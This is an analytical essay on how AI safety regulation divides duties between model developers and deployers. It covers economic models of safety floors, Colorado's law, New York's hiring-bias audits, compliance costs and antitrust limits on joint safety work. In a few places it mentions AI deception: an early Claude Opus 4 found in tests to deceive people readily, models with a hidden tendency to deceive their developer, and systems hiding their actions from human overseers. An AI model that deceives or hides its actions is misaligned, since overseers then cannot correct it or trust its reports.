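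deployer's profit = (1 − δ)rβ1 − c1(β1 − β0)²

Suppose the revenue share is fixed in advance, with r = 2 and δ = c0 = c1 = 1/2. The developer then earns β1 − β0²/2, and the deployer earns β1 − (β1 − β0)²/2.

The deployer moves last and adds safety until adding more would cost as much as it brings in. It reaches that point after adding 1 unit, whatever the developer supplied. The developer can therefore expect that if it supplies β0, final safety will be β0 + 1 and its own profit will be β0 + 1 − β0²/2, which is highest when β0 is 1. Without regulation, final safety is 2 and each company earns 1.5.

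Now suppose a regulator bans deployers from selling any product with a safety level below 1.7, which is lower than the 2 the product already reaches. If the developer now does no safety work, the deployer has to do all the work of reaching 1.7. That costs the deployer 1.445 and leaves it a profit of 0.255, so it still prefers selling the product to giving it up. The developer therefore spends nothing and earns 1.7 instead of 1.5, and final safety falls from 2 to 1.7.

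A developer that supplies no safety under a floor of θ earns θ, so it gains from doing this only if θ is above 1.5. Below that, it supplies as much as it would without regulation. At 2 or more, the floor keeps final safety at least as high as it was without regulation. Floors between 1.5 and 2 therefore reduce safety. More generally, the harmful range runs from β1 − β0/2 to β1, where β0 and β1 are the levels the companies would choose without regulation, provided that the deployer can afford to do all the work itself. The range is wider when the developer would have supplied more safety voluntarily.

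| Floor on developer | Floor on deployer | Developer supplies | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| None | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| None | 3 | 0.55 | 3 | 2.85 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Under the 1.7 floor, total spending on safety rises from 1 to 1.445 even though the product becomes less safe, because one company has to make all the improvements, and the last ones are expensive. A regulator that looked only at spending would think the rule had worked.

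The developer's work also falls over a much wider range of floors than final safety does. If the deployer's floor, θ, is above 2, the deployer would lose money without the developer's help, so the developer supplies θ − √(2θ), just enough to keep the deployer in the market. This is less than the developer's original contribution of 1 until the floor reaches about 3.7. With a floor of 3, for example, the product becomes 50% safer, but the developer does little more than half as much work as before. Such a rule may be good for customers, but it is a poor way to get developers to do more safety work.

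### Floors on both companies

Adding a floor of 1 on the developer restores final safety to 2, because the developer can no longer leave its part to the deployer, and the deployer adds its usual 1. In this example, any floor on the developer above about 0.63 would be enough, because the developer would then earn more by returning to its original level than by doing the minimum. A floor of 0.2 would be too low. The developer would supply only 0.2, earn 1.68 and leave final safety at 1.7. In the revised version of their paper, Laufer and colleagues also find that safety can fall when rules bind both companies, but not when rules bind only the developer.

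Laufer and colleagues also show that well-chosen floors on both companies can leave both better off. With floors of 2 and 4, each company in the example earns 2 instead of 1.5, and final safety doubles. An informal promise to meet these levels wouldn't be reliable. Once the developer had supplied 2, the deployer would add only 1, which would give the deployer 2.5 and the developer 1. The developer can foresee this, so it won't supply 2. A binding rule works because each company knows the other must comply.

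This may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation. But in the example, developers also have a selfish reason to ask for rules on applications alone. With a floor of 3 on the deployer and none on the developer, the deployer earns nothing and the developer earns 2.85, more than it earns under the pair of floors that benefits both.

The harmful effect doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that, if costs are quadratic, some floor on the deployer backfires for any revenue share that gives both companies something. The revised paper proves that a harmful floor also exists when the companies invest in performance as well as safety, provided both would invest in both without regulation. Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 combinations of rules and revenue shares, and found harmful rules even when the companies could choose the share that was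 jointly best for them. These results show that harmful floors exist, but not that regulators are likely to choose one. The proofs also cover only one deployer, and Laufer and colleagues leave open how competition between several would change the outcome.

### Why Tsoy finds no such effect

Tsoy models a developer that serves several competing deployers. The developer decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each deployer. The deployers do further safety training and compete for customers. In this model, a minimum safety standard below the level deployers already reach changes nothing, and a stricter standard never reduces the developer's investment in safety.

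The explanation lies in what the developer gets paid for. Tsoy measures safety training by the number of examples used. If the developer trains on n examples and a deployer on k of its own, the deployer's product is as safe as if the deployer had used

k + n^ρ

examples of its own. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the developer's examples are less relevant to any one deployer's business. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the developer's examples do the work of 100 of the deployer's. When a rule requires a deployer to reach a certain total, each contribution from the developer saves the deployer some training. The two companies negotiate the fee after the developer has done its part, so the deployer will pay more for a model that needs less extra work. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, the developer gets a share of the deployer's revenue but none of its savings.

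Tsoy attributes the different result to the earlier paper's quadratic costs and to its not modelling competition and bargaining directly. A small change to the worked example suggests that bargaining alone is enough to produce the difference. In the changed version, there is still one deployer and costs are still quadratic, but the companies agree on a fixed fee after the developer has finished, splitting the deployer's gain equally. Without a rule, the developer supplies 1 and the deployer adds 2, because the deployer now keeps all the revenue from any further improvement. Final safety is 3 and the developer earns 1.5. Under a floor of 2.7, the developer still supplies 1, because the deployer would pay less for a worse model, and a developer that supplied nothing would earn only about 0.88. Under a floor of 3.6, the developer supplies 1.2.

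The timing of the negotiation matters too. In the simulations by Laufer and colleagues, the companies also bargain, but only over shares of revenue and before either has done any safety work. The developer can then cut its safety work without losing any of its share.

Neither model fits real contracts well. Many developers sell access at a published price per token, which is neither a share of the customer's revenue nor a fee negotiated after inspecting the model. However, large customers can negotiate, and customers of any size may be able to switch to a safer competitor, which makes Tsoy's result more plausible. But deployers will pay extra only for safety they can recognise, and the chatbots that passed standard benchmarks while giving worse medical advice show how hard that can be. Developers may also profit from leaving safety work to deployers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*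 (2026) notes that developers supply the computing power deployers use to adapt a model, so they could sell more of it if deployers did more safety training.

Even if no rule backfires, the developer may do too little safety work, because in Tsoy's model it receives only part of the savings that this work creates for deployers. Deployers would jointly pay for more, but each negotiates alone. A moderate minimum safety requirement for the developer can therefore raise the whole industry's profit. Both models thus support putting a duty on the developer, though for different reasons. Tsoy also warns that if rules are too strict, deployers may stop using an AI model because compliance costs them more than the model saves, and a developer may leave the market because its own duties are too expensive.

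Tsoy's treatment of liability is harder to reconcile with Shavell's argument. If a regulator moves part of the existing liability from deployers to the developer, safety investment in the model doesn't change, because the developer charges a higher fee to cover its new costs. This result depends on both sides knowing the expected cost of accidents and including it in the price. If they can't, as with a rare harm that neither has experienced, who is legally responsible matters much more.

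### Catastrophic risk and research

Neither model is a good guide to catastrophic risk. Tsoy excludes it and considers only errors that become less frequent with more training data. Laufer and colleagues represent all harms by a single safety level, which the deployer can always raise if it spends enough. This assumption is reasonable when a hospital adds a filter to stop its chatbot from recommending doses. But the hospital could not correct a hidden tendency in the model to deceive its developer, so nobody would make up for the developer's lack of effort. A dangerous model could also cause harm inside the developer's laboratory before any deployer had used it. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that adapting a model can weaken its existing safety training, but in their game a deployer never makes the product less safe.

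Both models also treat safety as something a company can buy at a known price, but safety research can lower that price or make a new kind of safety possible. The worked example with a fixed revenue share shows how a rule on deployers might weaken the developer's incentive to do such research. If research would halve the developer's cost of providing safety, cutting c0 from 1/2 to 1/4, then without a rule the developer would supply 2 and earn 2 instead of 1.5, so it would pay up to 0.5 for the research. Under the 1.7 floor on the deployer, the developer already earns 1.7 without the research, so it would pay only 0.3.

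By contrast, the rule makes research more valuable to the deployer. Research that halved c1 would be worth 0.5 without the rule and about 1.75 with it, provided it came before the developer made its choice. The rule would thus lead deployers to do more research and developers to do less. That might help with questions such as how doctors respond to a chatbot's mistakes, which a hospital is well placed to study, but it would hurt research on a model's internal workings, which the hospital usually can't examine.

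Neither paper tests its theoretical predictions on real companies. To do so, researchers would have to measure the safety of both the developer's model and the finished product, before and after a rule on deployers took effect. Laufer and colleagues predict that some modest rules would make the developer's model less safe, while Tsoy predicts that they would have no effect. Comparing states would reveal little, because developers generally sell the same models everywhere. Comparing uses might work better. If a law covered hiring but not marketing, researchers could test whether successive versions of a model improved more slowly at avoiding bias in hiring than in marketing.

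They would also need to see contracts to find out whether developers charge more for safer models and how often they renegotiate. Measuring the effect on research would require developers' budgets by project, since a developer may have made a model safer through more training with old methods rather than new research. The spending reports in Becker's proposed California bill could supply some of this information if they were detailed enough.

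### Colorado's division of duties

A Colorado law divides duties between developers and deployers of automated systems that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

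The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a developer to tell deployers about a system's intended uses, the kinds of data used to train it, its known limitations and how people should monitor it. The developer must also report material updates. A deployer must tell people that it uses the system. If the system contributes to a decision against someone, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days and, on request, offer a human review if commercially reasonable.

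These duties set no minimum level of safety, so the law doesn't create the kind of floor that backfires in the model. The law it replaced, Colorado's 2024 act, came closer. It would have required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but the state repealed it before it took effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists that duty among the provisions that legislators dropped, along with deployers' risk management programmes and annual impact assessments. The repeal also removed developers' duty to report known discrimination risks to the attorney general and deployers within 90 days of discovering them, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

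Human review could still lead the developer of a hiring tool to spend less on finding errors, if the developer expected employers' staff to correct them. Review would be a poor substitute. If the tool wrongly rejected 100 qualified applicants, 20 of them requested a review and reviewers corrected 15 of those decisions, the other 85 applicants would still be wrongly rejected. The duty to disclose "known" limitations doesn't help much either, because a developer that tests less knows of fewer limitations to disclose.

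Existing discrimination law gives developers a stronger reason to be careful. In discrimination cases, the new law divides responsibility by each company's relative fault, though Mondaq's *Colorado Overhauls Its AI Law* (2026) notes that developers are generally liable only for uses they intended or marketed. The law also voids contracts that would make one company pay for another's discrimination violations. A developer found 60% responsible for $1 million in damages would owe $600,000 and could not use such a contract to make the employer pay it. The developer could still raise its price to cover the risk, as in Tsoy's model, but one with a less biased tool would have less risk to cover.

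The company that trained the underlying model may have none of these duties. Under Colorado's law, the "developer" of a hiring tool may be a small software company that built it on someone else's general-purpose model. National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) explains that the law doesn't cover general-purpose language models if nobody configures or markets them for consequential decisions and their terms of use prohibit that use. A company that makes a component is also exempt if another company builds it into a covered system without the maker's knowledge.

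In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the hiring-tool company is therefore the deployer and the frontier developer is the developer. The tool company has to describe its product's known limitations, but the law may not require the frontier developer to provide the information needed to do so. The frontier developer still has a reason to reduce bias if tool companies can identify less biased models and will pay more for them. Otherwise, it can leave the problem to them. Requiring frontier developers to test for bias in foreseeable uses and share the results would reduce this risk and help tool companies choose a safer model.

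The effects will take time to appear. Until 2030, the attorney general must give companies 60 days to correct a violation before suing, where correction is possible. A federal court order has also temporarily barred the attorney general from starting enforcement, although companies must still comply from 1 January. Testing current models for bias in hiring and lending before enforcement begins would give researchers a baseline for judging whether the law changes developers' behaviour.

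## How compliance work can displace research

A duty placed on the right company can still reduce safety research there if researchers have to spend their time on required tests and paperwork instead. Legislators may also write a test into law that later becomes useless, or companies may aim to pass the test rather than make their systems safer. Lawyers may discourage candid publication, and fixed costs may drive out small developers and academic groups. There is good evidence that required tests can be poor and some evidence that companies withhold the results, but very little on how compliance affects researchers' time.

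### A fictional safety team

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an essay from 2023, illustrates the crowding-out argument with a fictional American regulator that must approve every new AI model. Alice, a safety researcher, suspects that her company's model has dangerous abilities that the standard checks miss. But the regulator is holding up the launch because the model has become slightly worse at recognising people with facial tattoos, heavy piercings or partly shaved heads. Alice's manager agrees that this hardly matters, but tells her not to put that in an email and orders her to work only on fixing it. Congress passed the rules before the invention of the technology that worries Alice, and nobody has begun to update them.

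The essay describes its stories as archetypes more than predictions, so they are not evidence that any of this happens. Alice's story would come true only if the company gave her the regulator's questions instead of hiring someone else to answer them, and the regulator gave no credit for her investigation. The company was also eager to launch and might have stopped her even without a regulator. Alice had already spent two months on her investigation and a colleague had spent one, without finding anything dangerous, and the manager's boss had begun to lose patience after three weeks.

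One reply is that aircraft makers also do a lot of paperwork under rules that change slowly, and flying is probably much safer as a result. A defender of the essay can answer that engineers broadly agree on what makes an aircraft safe, while AI researchers disagree about the main danger, so legislators are more likely to require the wrong work from AI developers. That is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring developers to investigate risks and justify their conclusions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, gave another reply in a comment on a similar essay, *AI Regulation is Unsafe*. He wrote that supporters of regulation know it often goes wrong, but expect a world without it to be worse.

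The 2023 essay compares AI regulation with the review boards that approve research on people. The rules behind those boards have sometimes stopped safety research. Peter Pronovost and colleagues tested a checklist for preventing catheter infections in Michigan intensive care units, and infections fell by up to 66%. In 2007 a federal office objected that the project lacked proper ethical review and patients' consent, and hospitals stopped collecting data until the office changed its position a few months later. Compliance rules can therefore displace safety research, though this case doesn't show how often they do.

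Some simple arithmetic shows what researchers would have to measure. Suppose that a law requires c hours of compliance work from a safety team, that a fraction φ of this work produces new knowledge, and that the company hires people for h additional hours of safety work. The research lost is

(1 − φ)·c − h

If complying with a law takes up the time of ten of a company's researchers, and a fifth of that work is new research, the company loses the equivalent of eight researchers. Hiring six people would reduce the loss to two, and hiring ten would turn it into a gain of two, although some of that gain may be a loss to the universities they came from. AI developers don't publish the figures needed for this calculation.

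### Researchers' time and small developers

In a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of research institutions and federal agencies, scientists at American universities with federal grants estimated that they spent 44% of their project time on administrative requirements, including grant applications and progress reports. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how much more research the scientists would have done under lighter rules.

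Most of the available figures for AI laws are forecasts. The EU figures below come from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act and a study it commissioned. The New York figures come from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, who in 2025 used several language models to estimate the work an earlier version of the RAISE Act would require.

| Rule | What the estimate covers | Estimated cost |
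|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Meeting the requirements for an average system worth €170,000 | €6,000–7,000 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Verifying compliance | €3,000–7,500 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | A quality management system, for a company that has none | €193,000–330,000, then about €71,000 a year |
| New York RAISE Act | First year | 1,070–2,810 hours |
| New York RAISE Act | Each later year | 280–1,600 hours |

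The EU figures concern products such as hiring tools, not frontier models, and they predate ChatGPT. The highest New York figure is about one and a half full-time jobs, which is very little for a frontier developer with thousands of staff. But the amount of research lost also depends on who does the work, which an estimate in hours leaves out. A company would lose far more research by giving the work to the only two people who know how to test its models for deception than by giving it to a new compliance officer.

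Fixed costs are a bigger problem for small companies. Setting up a quality management system for €330,000 would cost a company with €10 million in annual revenue 3.3% of that revenue, but would cost a large company a negligible share. For this reason, legislators have mostly exempted small developers from frontier duties. A federal draft from June 2026 applied those duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The industry group NetChoice still objected that the draft's audits could expose entrepreneurs' trade secrets. Academic groups also have some protection, because the EU's AI Act doesn't cover models developed solely for scientific research.

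In another of the 2023 essay's stories, a small group cannot get a regulator's permission to use chips for a harmless interpretability experiment. Large labs and defence contractors get permission easily, because officials designed the forms around the kind of requests those organisations make. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois don't require permission to use chips. California's proposed cap on computing power for automated AI research is closer to the story, since it would also restrict automated safety research unless legislators exempted that work.

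Evidence from inside frontier developers is anecdotal and mostly about competition. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days, and people familiar with the testing blamed pressure to release models quickly. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, partly because people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Neither report mentions compliance work. But people who resign over safety or speak to journalists about it are probably not the most likely to complain about safety rules, so the lack of such complaints is only weak evidence that compliance work doesn't displace research.

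### What New York's hiring audits measured

New York City's Local Law 144 offers much better evidence on the quality of required tests. Since July 2023, employers in the city who use certain automated hiring tools have had to hire an independent auditor every year to test them for racial and gender bias, and to publish a summary. The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

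If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under a convention called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require anyone to fix a biased tool.

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argued that this test cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores most of the distribution of scores. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply, and that 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, the selection rates are 18% for men and 2% for women, and the true ratio is 0.11. Filippi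 and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, a company that sells audits, but that doesn't affect the mathematics. They published their criticism before the law took effect, and the city kept the median test.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. Nearly all tested only the groups named in the law, so they didn't check for bias by age or disability. Some used invented applicants with randomly generated scores, so they don't show how the tool treats real people. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. If all of those applicants belonged to the group being examined, 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8. If they instead had the same mix of backgrounds as the other applicants, 28% could.

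Even with better data, a required test may examine the wrong stage of hiring. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. An audit that compared only those two figures would find no significant disparity. The researchers followed candidates through each stage and found five disparities, including impact ratios of 0.79 in shortlisting for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.76 for full-time jobs.

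These studies show that a company can comply with the law while learning little about its system. They don't show that compliance displaced better research, since many employers might have done no testing without the law.

There is less evidence on whether companies manipulate the test. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts. One said that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results" from a client's data. Another described a client that had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women. Interviews can't show how common such practices are. Researchers could look for an unusual number of impact ratios just above 0.8, as Aghion and colleagues found a dip in patenting just below the French 50-employee threshold. Gerchick and colleagues have published data that could be used for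 a first attempt.

### What companies don't publish

Local Law 144 also provides the best evidence that legal risk discourages publication. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job applicant might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the others didn't necessarily break it. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

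Fewer than 5% of the published impact ratios were below 0.8. That looked suspiciously good, because audit professionals had said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors reported that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. One employer removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 in two groups. *Auditing the Audits*, which had a larger sample, found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two results can both be true because each audit contains many ratios.

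An employer could have a financial reason to hide a bad result. A year of fines at the maximum $1,500 a day comes to $547,500, while a published disparity could help applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may therefore advise against publishing, though they say they cannot prove this with their data. Weak enforcement makes that advice more attractive. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

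Frontier developers could receive similar advice because, as with chatbots, a candid study may later become evidence in court. California's SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives lawyers another reason to review what researchers write. But the law also protects employees who report serious dangers, so its overall effect on candour is unclear. Companies may also withhold research for commercial reasons. In 2025 *WIRED* reported that an economist had left OpenAI alleging that its economic research was turning into advocacy. The dispute concerned unwelcome findings on jobs rather than a legal duty.

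### Required work that produced new knowledge

Required tests can also lead to important discoveries. In 2008, after concerns that an earlier diabetes drug caused heart attacks, the US Food and Drug Administration told companies to show that new diabetes drugs did not cause an unacceptable increase in heart risk. One of the resulting trials followed 7,020 patients and found in 2015 that the drug empagliflozin reduced deaths from cardiovascular disease by 38%. Doctors now use drugs of this type to treat heart failure, even in people without diabetes. The requirement produced new knowledge because nobody knew the answer and the trial was large enough to find it, two conditions that New York's hiring audits mostly do not meet.

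Even so, Local Law 144 prompted some research by people who did not have to comply with it. Auditors developed a broader method in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which adds checks on governance and risk assessment to the required statistics. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that automates much of the required audit. Their company sells such tools, but automation could reduce the time skilled staff spend on compliance. The law also led to the public dataset of audits and the criticism of the median test. It therefore probably increased the total amount of research on auditing, even though the audits themselves were poor.

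A duty can also strengthen the position of safety staff inside a company. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had used the law as an opportunity to adopt broader responsible AI practices. One said that documenting the system helped employees see they were entitled to a say in how their company used AI. These auditors had an interest in saying so, because some earned more from additional services than from audits.

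The EU's code of practice is more explicit about staffing. Under the code, frontier developers should give the people who manage severe risks enough staff, money and computing power. The recommended time for most evaluations of such risks is at least 20 working days, a figure a safety team could cite when a manager wants to launch within a week. If the *Financial Times* report about OpenAI is accurate, a rule like this would have given its testers more time. Developers don't publish enough about their staffing to show whether the code has increased testing time since.

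Some of the most striking findings have come from testing that no law required. In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 at Anthropic's request and advised against releasing it because it deceived people so readily in tests. Anthropic published the result. This weakens the claim that safety research depends on legislation, but a company can stop voluntary testing when it becomes inconvenient.

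### Other reasons for short-term research

A decline in long-term research after a law is passed doesn't prove that the law caused it. On 3 December 2026, four weeks before New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. Someone who counted the team's projects before and after January could easily, but wrongly, conclude that compliance work had displaced the long-term research.

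Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) instead gives research reasons for the team's new priorities. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while methods that translate a model's internal activity into text were making good progress. Anthropic already uses such methods to help monitor its models, although they aren't reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The new priorities may still leave some exploratory questions unstudied. But if the team is right about which methods work, the change could produce more useful knowledge overall.

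A company may also turn to short-term work because it expects very capable systems soon or because a competitor has released a better product. To isolate the effect of compliance, researchers would need time records from safety teams at companies just above and just below a legal threshold, from before and after the law took effect. Even that comparison would be weak because there are so few frontier developers. Interviews about why particular projects ended might be more informative.

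### Antitrust law and joint safety work

Antitrust law may reduce safety research by discouraging competitors from working together. Joint research would let companies share the cost of expensive tests, and it would ease the problem of copying because those who benefit would also pay. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources. An analysis in Lawfare makes a similar case and recommends legal protection or clearer guidance.

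The evidence for this effect is thin, partly because researchers cannot observe projects that companies never start. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that most of the harm comes from losing those projects. That may be right, but it also makes the claim hard to disprove. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which campaigns for lighter regulation, has asked federal agencies to create safe harbours for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Some joint work already happens; in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published the results.

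The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. American courts are usually hostile to competitors who agree to restrict output, which an agreement to release models more slowly would do. A shared test for dangerous biological knowledge is less risky because it need not affect prices or supply. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up, in an essay summarised in Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. He wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*, OpenAI's policy chief said the three companies had already been working together for several weeks.

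Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including those about a waiver. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Scripps News, 2026) adds that the agreement allegedly harmed paying subscribers. Although the suit concerns the speed of development rather than joint research, it could make company lawyers more cautious about what safety researchers say to their counterparts elsewhere.

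Regulators have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an exemption at the same time. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024 and began seeking comments on a replacement in February 2026. Several experts in the Chamber's *The Prompt* wanted the replacement to restore safe harbours.

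A 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity is a possible template. It told companies that sharing technical information about threats was unlikely to break antitrust law, as long as they didn't exchange information about prices, output or business plans. A similar statement could cover test methods, newly discovered ways around safeguards and signs of deception in AI models. It would not settle whether companies may agree to delay a model.

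Guidance also doesn't stop private lawsuits, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' suit. Only Congress can give firm protection. If companies register a joint research project under an existing law, courts must weigh its benefits, and successful plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses instead of triple damages. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for agreements on pace. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal models.

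A narrow exemption seems wiser than a broad one. The carmakers allegedly conspired to delay pollution controls by agreeing to share research and patents. No company could gain an advantage by inventing a better device, so none had much reason to hurry. AI developers could use a joint safety programme in the same way, unless the exemption left each free to publish its own results and adopt stricter safeguards than the others.

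### Which remedies would help

Rules that set outcomes instead of methods don't tie researchers to an obsolete test. Bryan and Teodoridis favour such rules, and want regulators to be able to change them quickly. Such rules work best where regulators can measure the outcome. For example, New York could require hiring tools to meet a minimum impact ratio, but companies would then have even more reason to choose favourable data or claim that the law didn't cover them. Regulators have no agreed outcome to measure for loss of human control, so they would still have to judge methods.

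Scheduled revision addresses outdated tests more directly. A required test could expire after two years unless the regulator showed that it still provided useful information. However, one auditor told Groves and colleagues that New York's switch from average scores to the median test caused delays and additional work. A regulator could reduce this disruption by announcing changes well in advance and by removing an old test whenever it adds a new one.

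Credit for new methods would most help someone in Alice's position, because her investigation could count towards approval. The EU's code of practice supports the idea in principle, saying that regulators should recognise new methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. But a company could use such credit to replace a hard test with an easy one. To prevent this, a regulator could require the company to run both tests on the same models, including some with deliberately planted faults, and accept the new test only if it found at least as many faults as the old one. Credit should also depend on the quality of an investigation and not on whether it finds a danger, or researchers would avoid questions that might have a reassuring answer.

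Shared reporting formats would save time. If four governments each require 1,000 hours of reporting, and 800 of those hours cover the same material, four separate reports take 4,000 hours, while one common report with four 200-hour supplements takes 1,600. A common format would also make results easier to compare. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine items that every fairness audit should disclose and argues that reporting them would take little extra work, because auditors have usually calculated most of them already. Gerchick and colleagues also want a central public archive, so that employers can't quietly replace an old audit with a new one.

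A standard form won't make a company publish a result that could be used against it, or submit a report if it can decide for itself that the law doesn't apply. New York could address the second problem by requiring employers that use hiring software to file either an audit or a short explanation of why they are exempt. Researchers could then tell employers that had no covered tool from those that had ignored the law, a distinction that 155 students with half an hour per employer could not make.

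## Whether present-day harms and future risks compete for the same rules and money

Campaigners for AI regulation have long argued over whether work on catastrophic risk takes effort away from helping people whom AI is harming now. If it does, a rule meant to serve both aims will be hard to pass and fund.

### What the camps believe

Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, call the two camps "ethicists" and "doomers". The ethicists focus on existing problems, such as widespread surveillance and miserable working conditions for the people who label training data. They regard forecasts of human extinction as speculation, and some consider them a trick companies use to draw attention away from what their current products do. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, objected to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI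 poses risks today. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also called such fears exaggerated and wanted policymakers to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and child sexual abuse material, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

People who put catastrophic risk first argue from the number of lives at stake. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% probability that human-level AI could lead to an outcome such as human extinction. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives, far more than anyone attributes to chatbots or hiring software.

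A funder cannot decide where to put the next $1 million from the 5% estimate alone. The money would save 8,000 lives on average if it lowered the probability of extinction by one in a million, but less than a hundredth of a life if it lowered the probability by one in a trillion. Nobody can say which is closer to the truth, whereas a hospital can count the dangerous answers that its chatbot no longer gives. Someone can therefore accept the estimate and still prefer to fund work on present-day harms.

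Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that legislators need not choose between present-day harms and future risks, because both require oversight of design, training and release. They give the example of red teaming, which can reveal both offensive output and dangerous knowledge. They also argue that laws on present-day harms would give legislators something to amend when new dangers appear, and that fear of catastrophe could win support for regulation from people who care little about discrimination or privacy.

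The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* lists three measures that would address both kinds of harm: legal liability, scrutiny of how companies develop general-purpose models, and human oversight of automated decisions. The centre works on large-scale risks, but it took the first two from the AI Now Institute, which is better known for work on present-day harms. Arnold and Toner add public expertise, better measurement, independent audits and a government system for tracking incidents.

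*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present-day harms can make a catastrophe more likely. For instance, false information that leads people to distrust health officials would make a deadly pandemic harder to contain. The paper proposes such mechanisms but doesn't estimate how much they matter.

These lists show that the camps can support the same laws, but those laws may need different research for each camp's concerns. A bank employee can correct an unfair loan refusal if the law gives them the authority and enough time, but they could not correct a system that hid its actions or worked too fast to follow. A red team looking for insults can read the model's answers, while one looking for help with biological weapons may need months of laboratory trials. A legislator who voted for "human oversight" or "red teaming" would still have to decide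 which kind companies must pay for.

### Public attention

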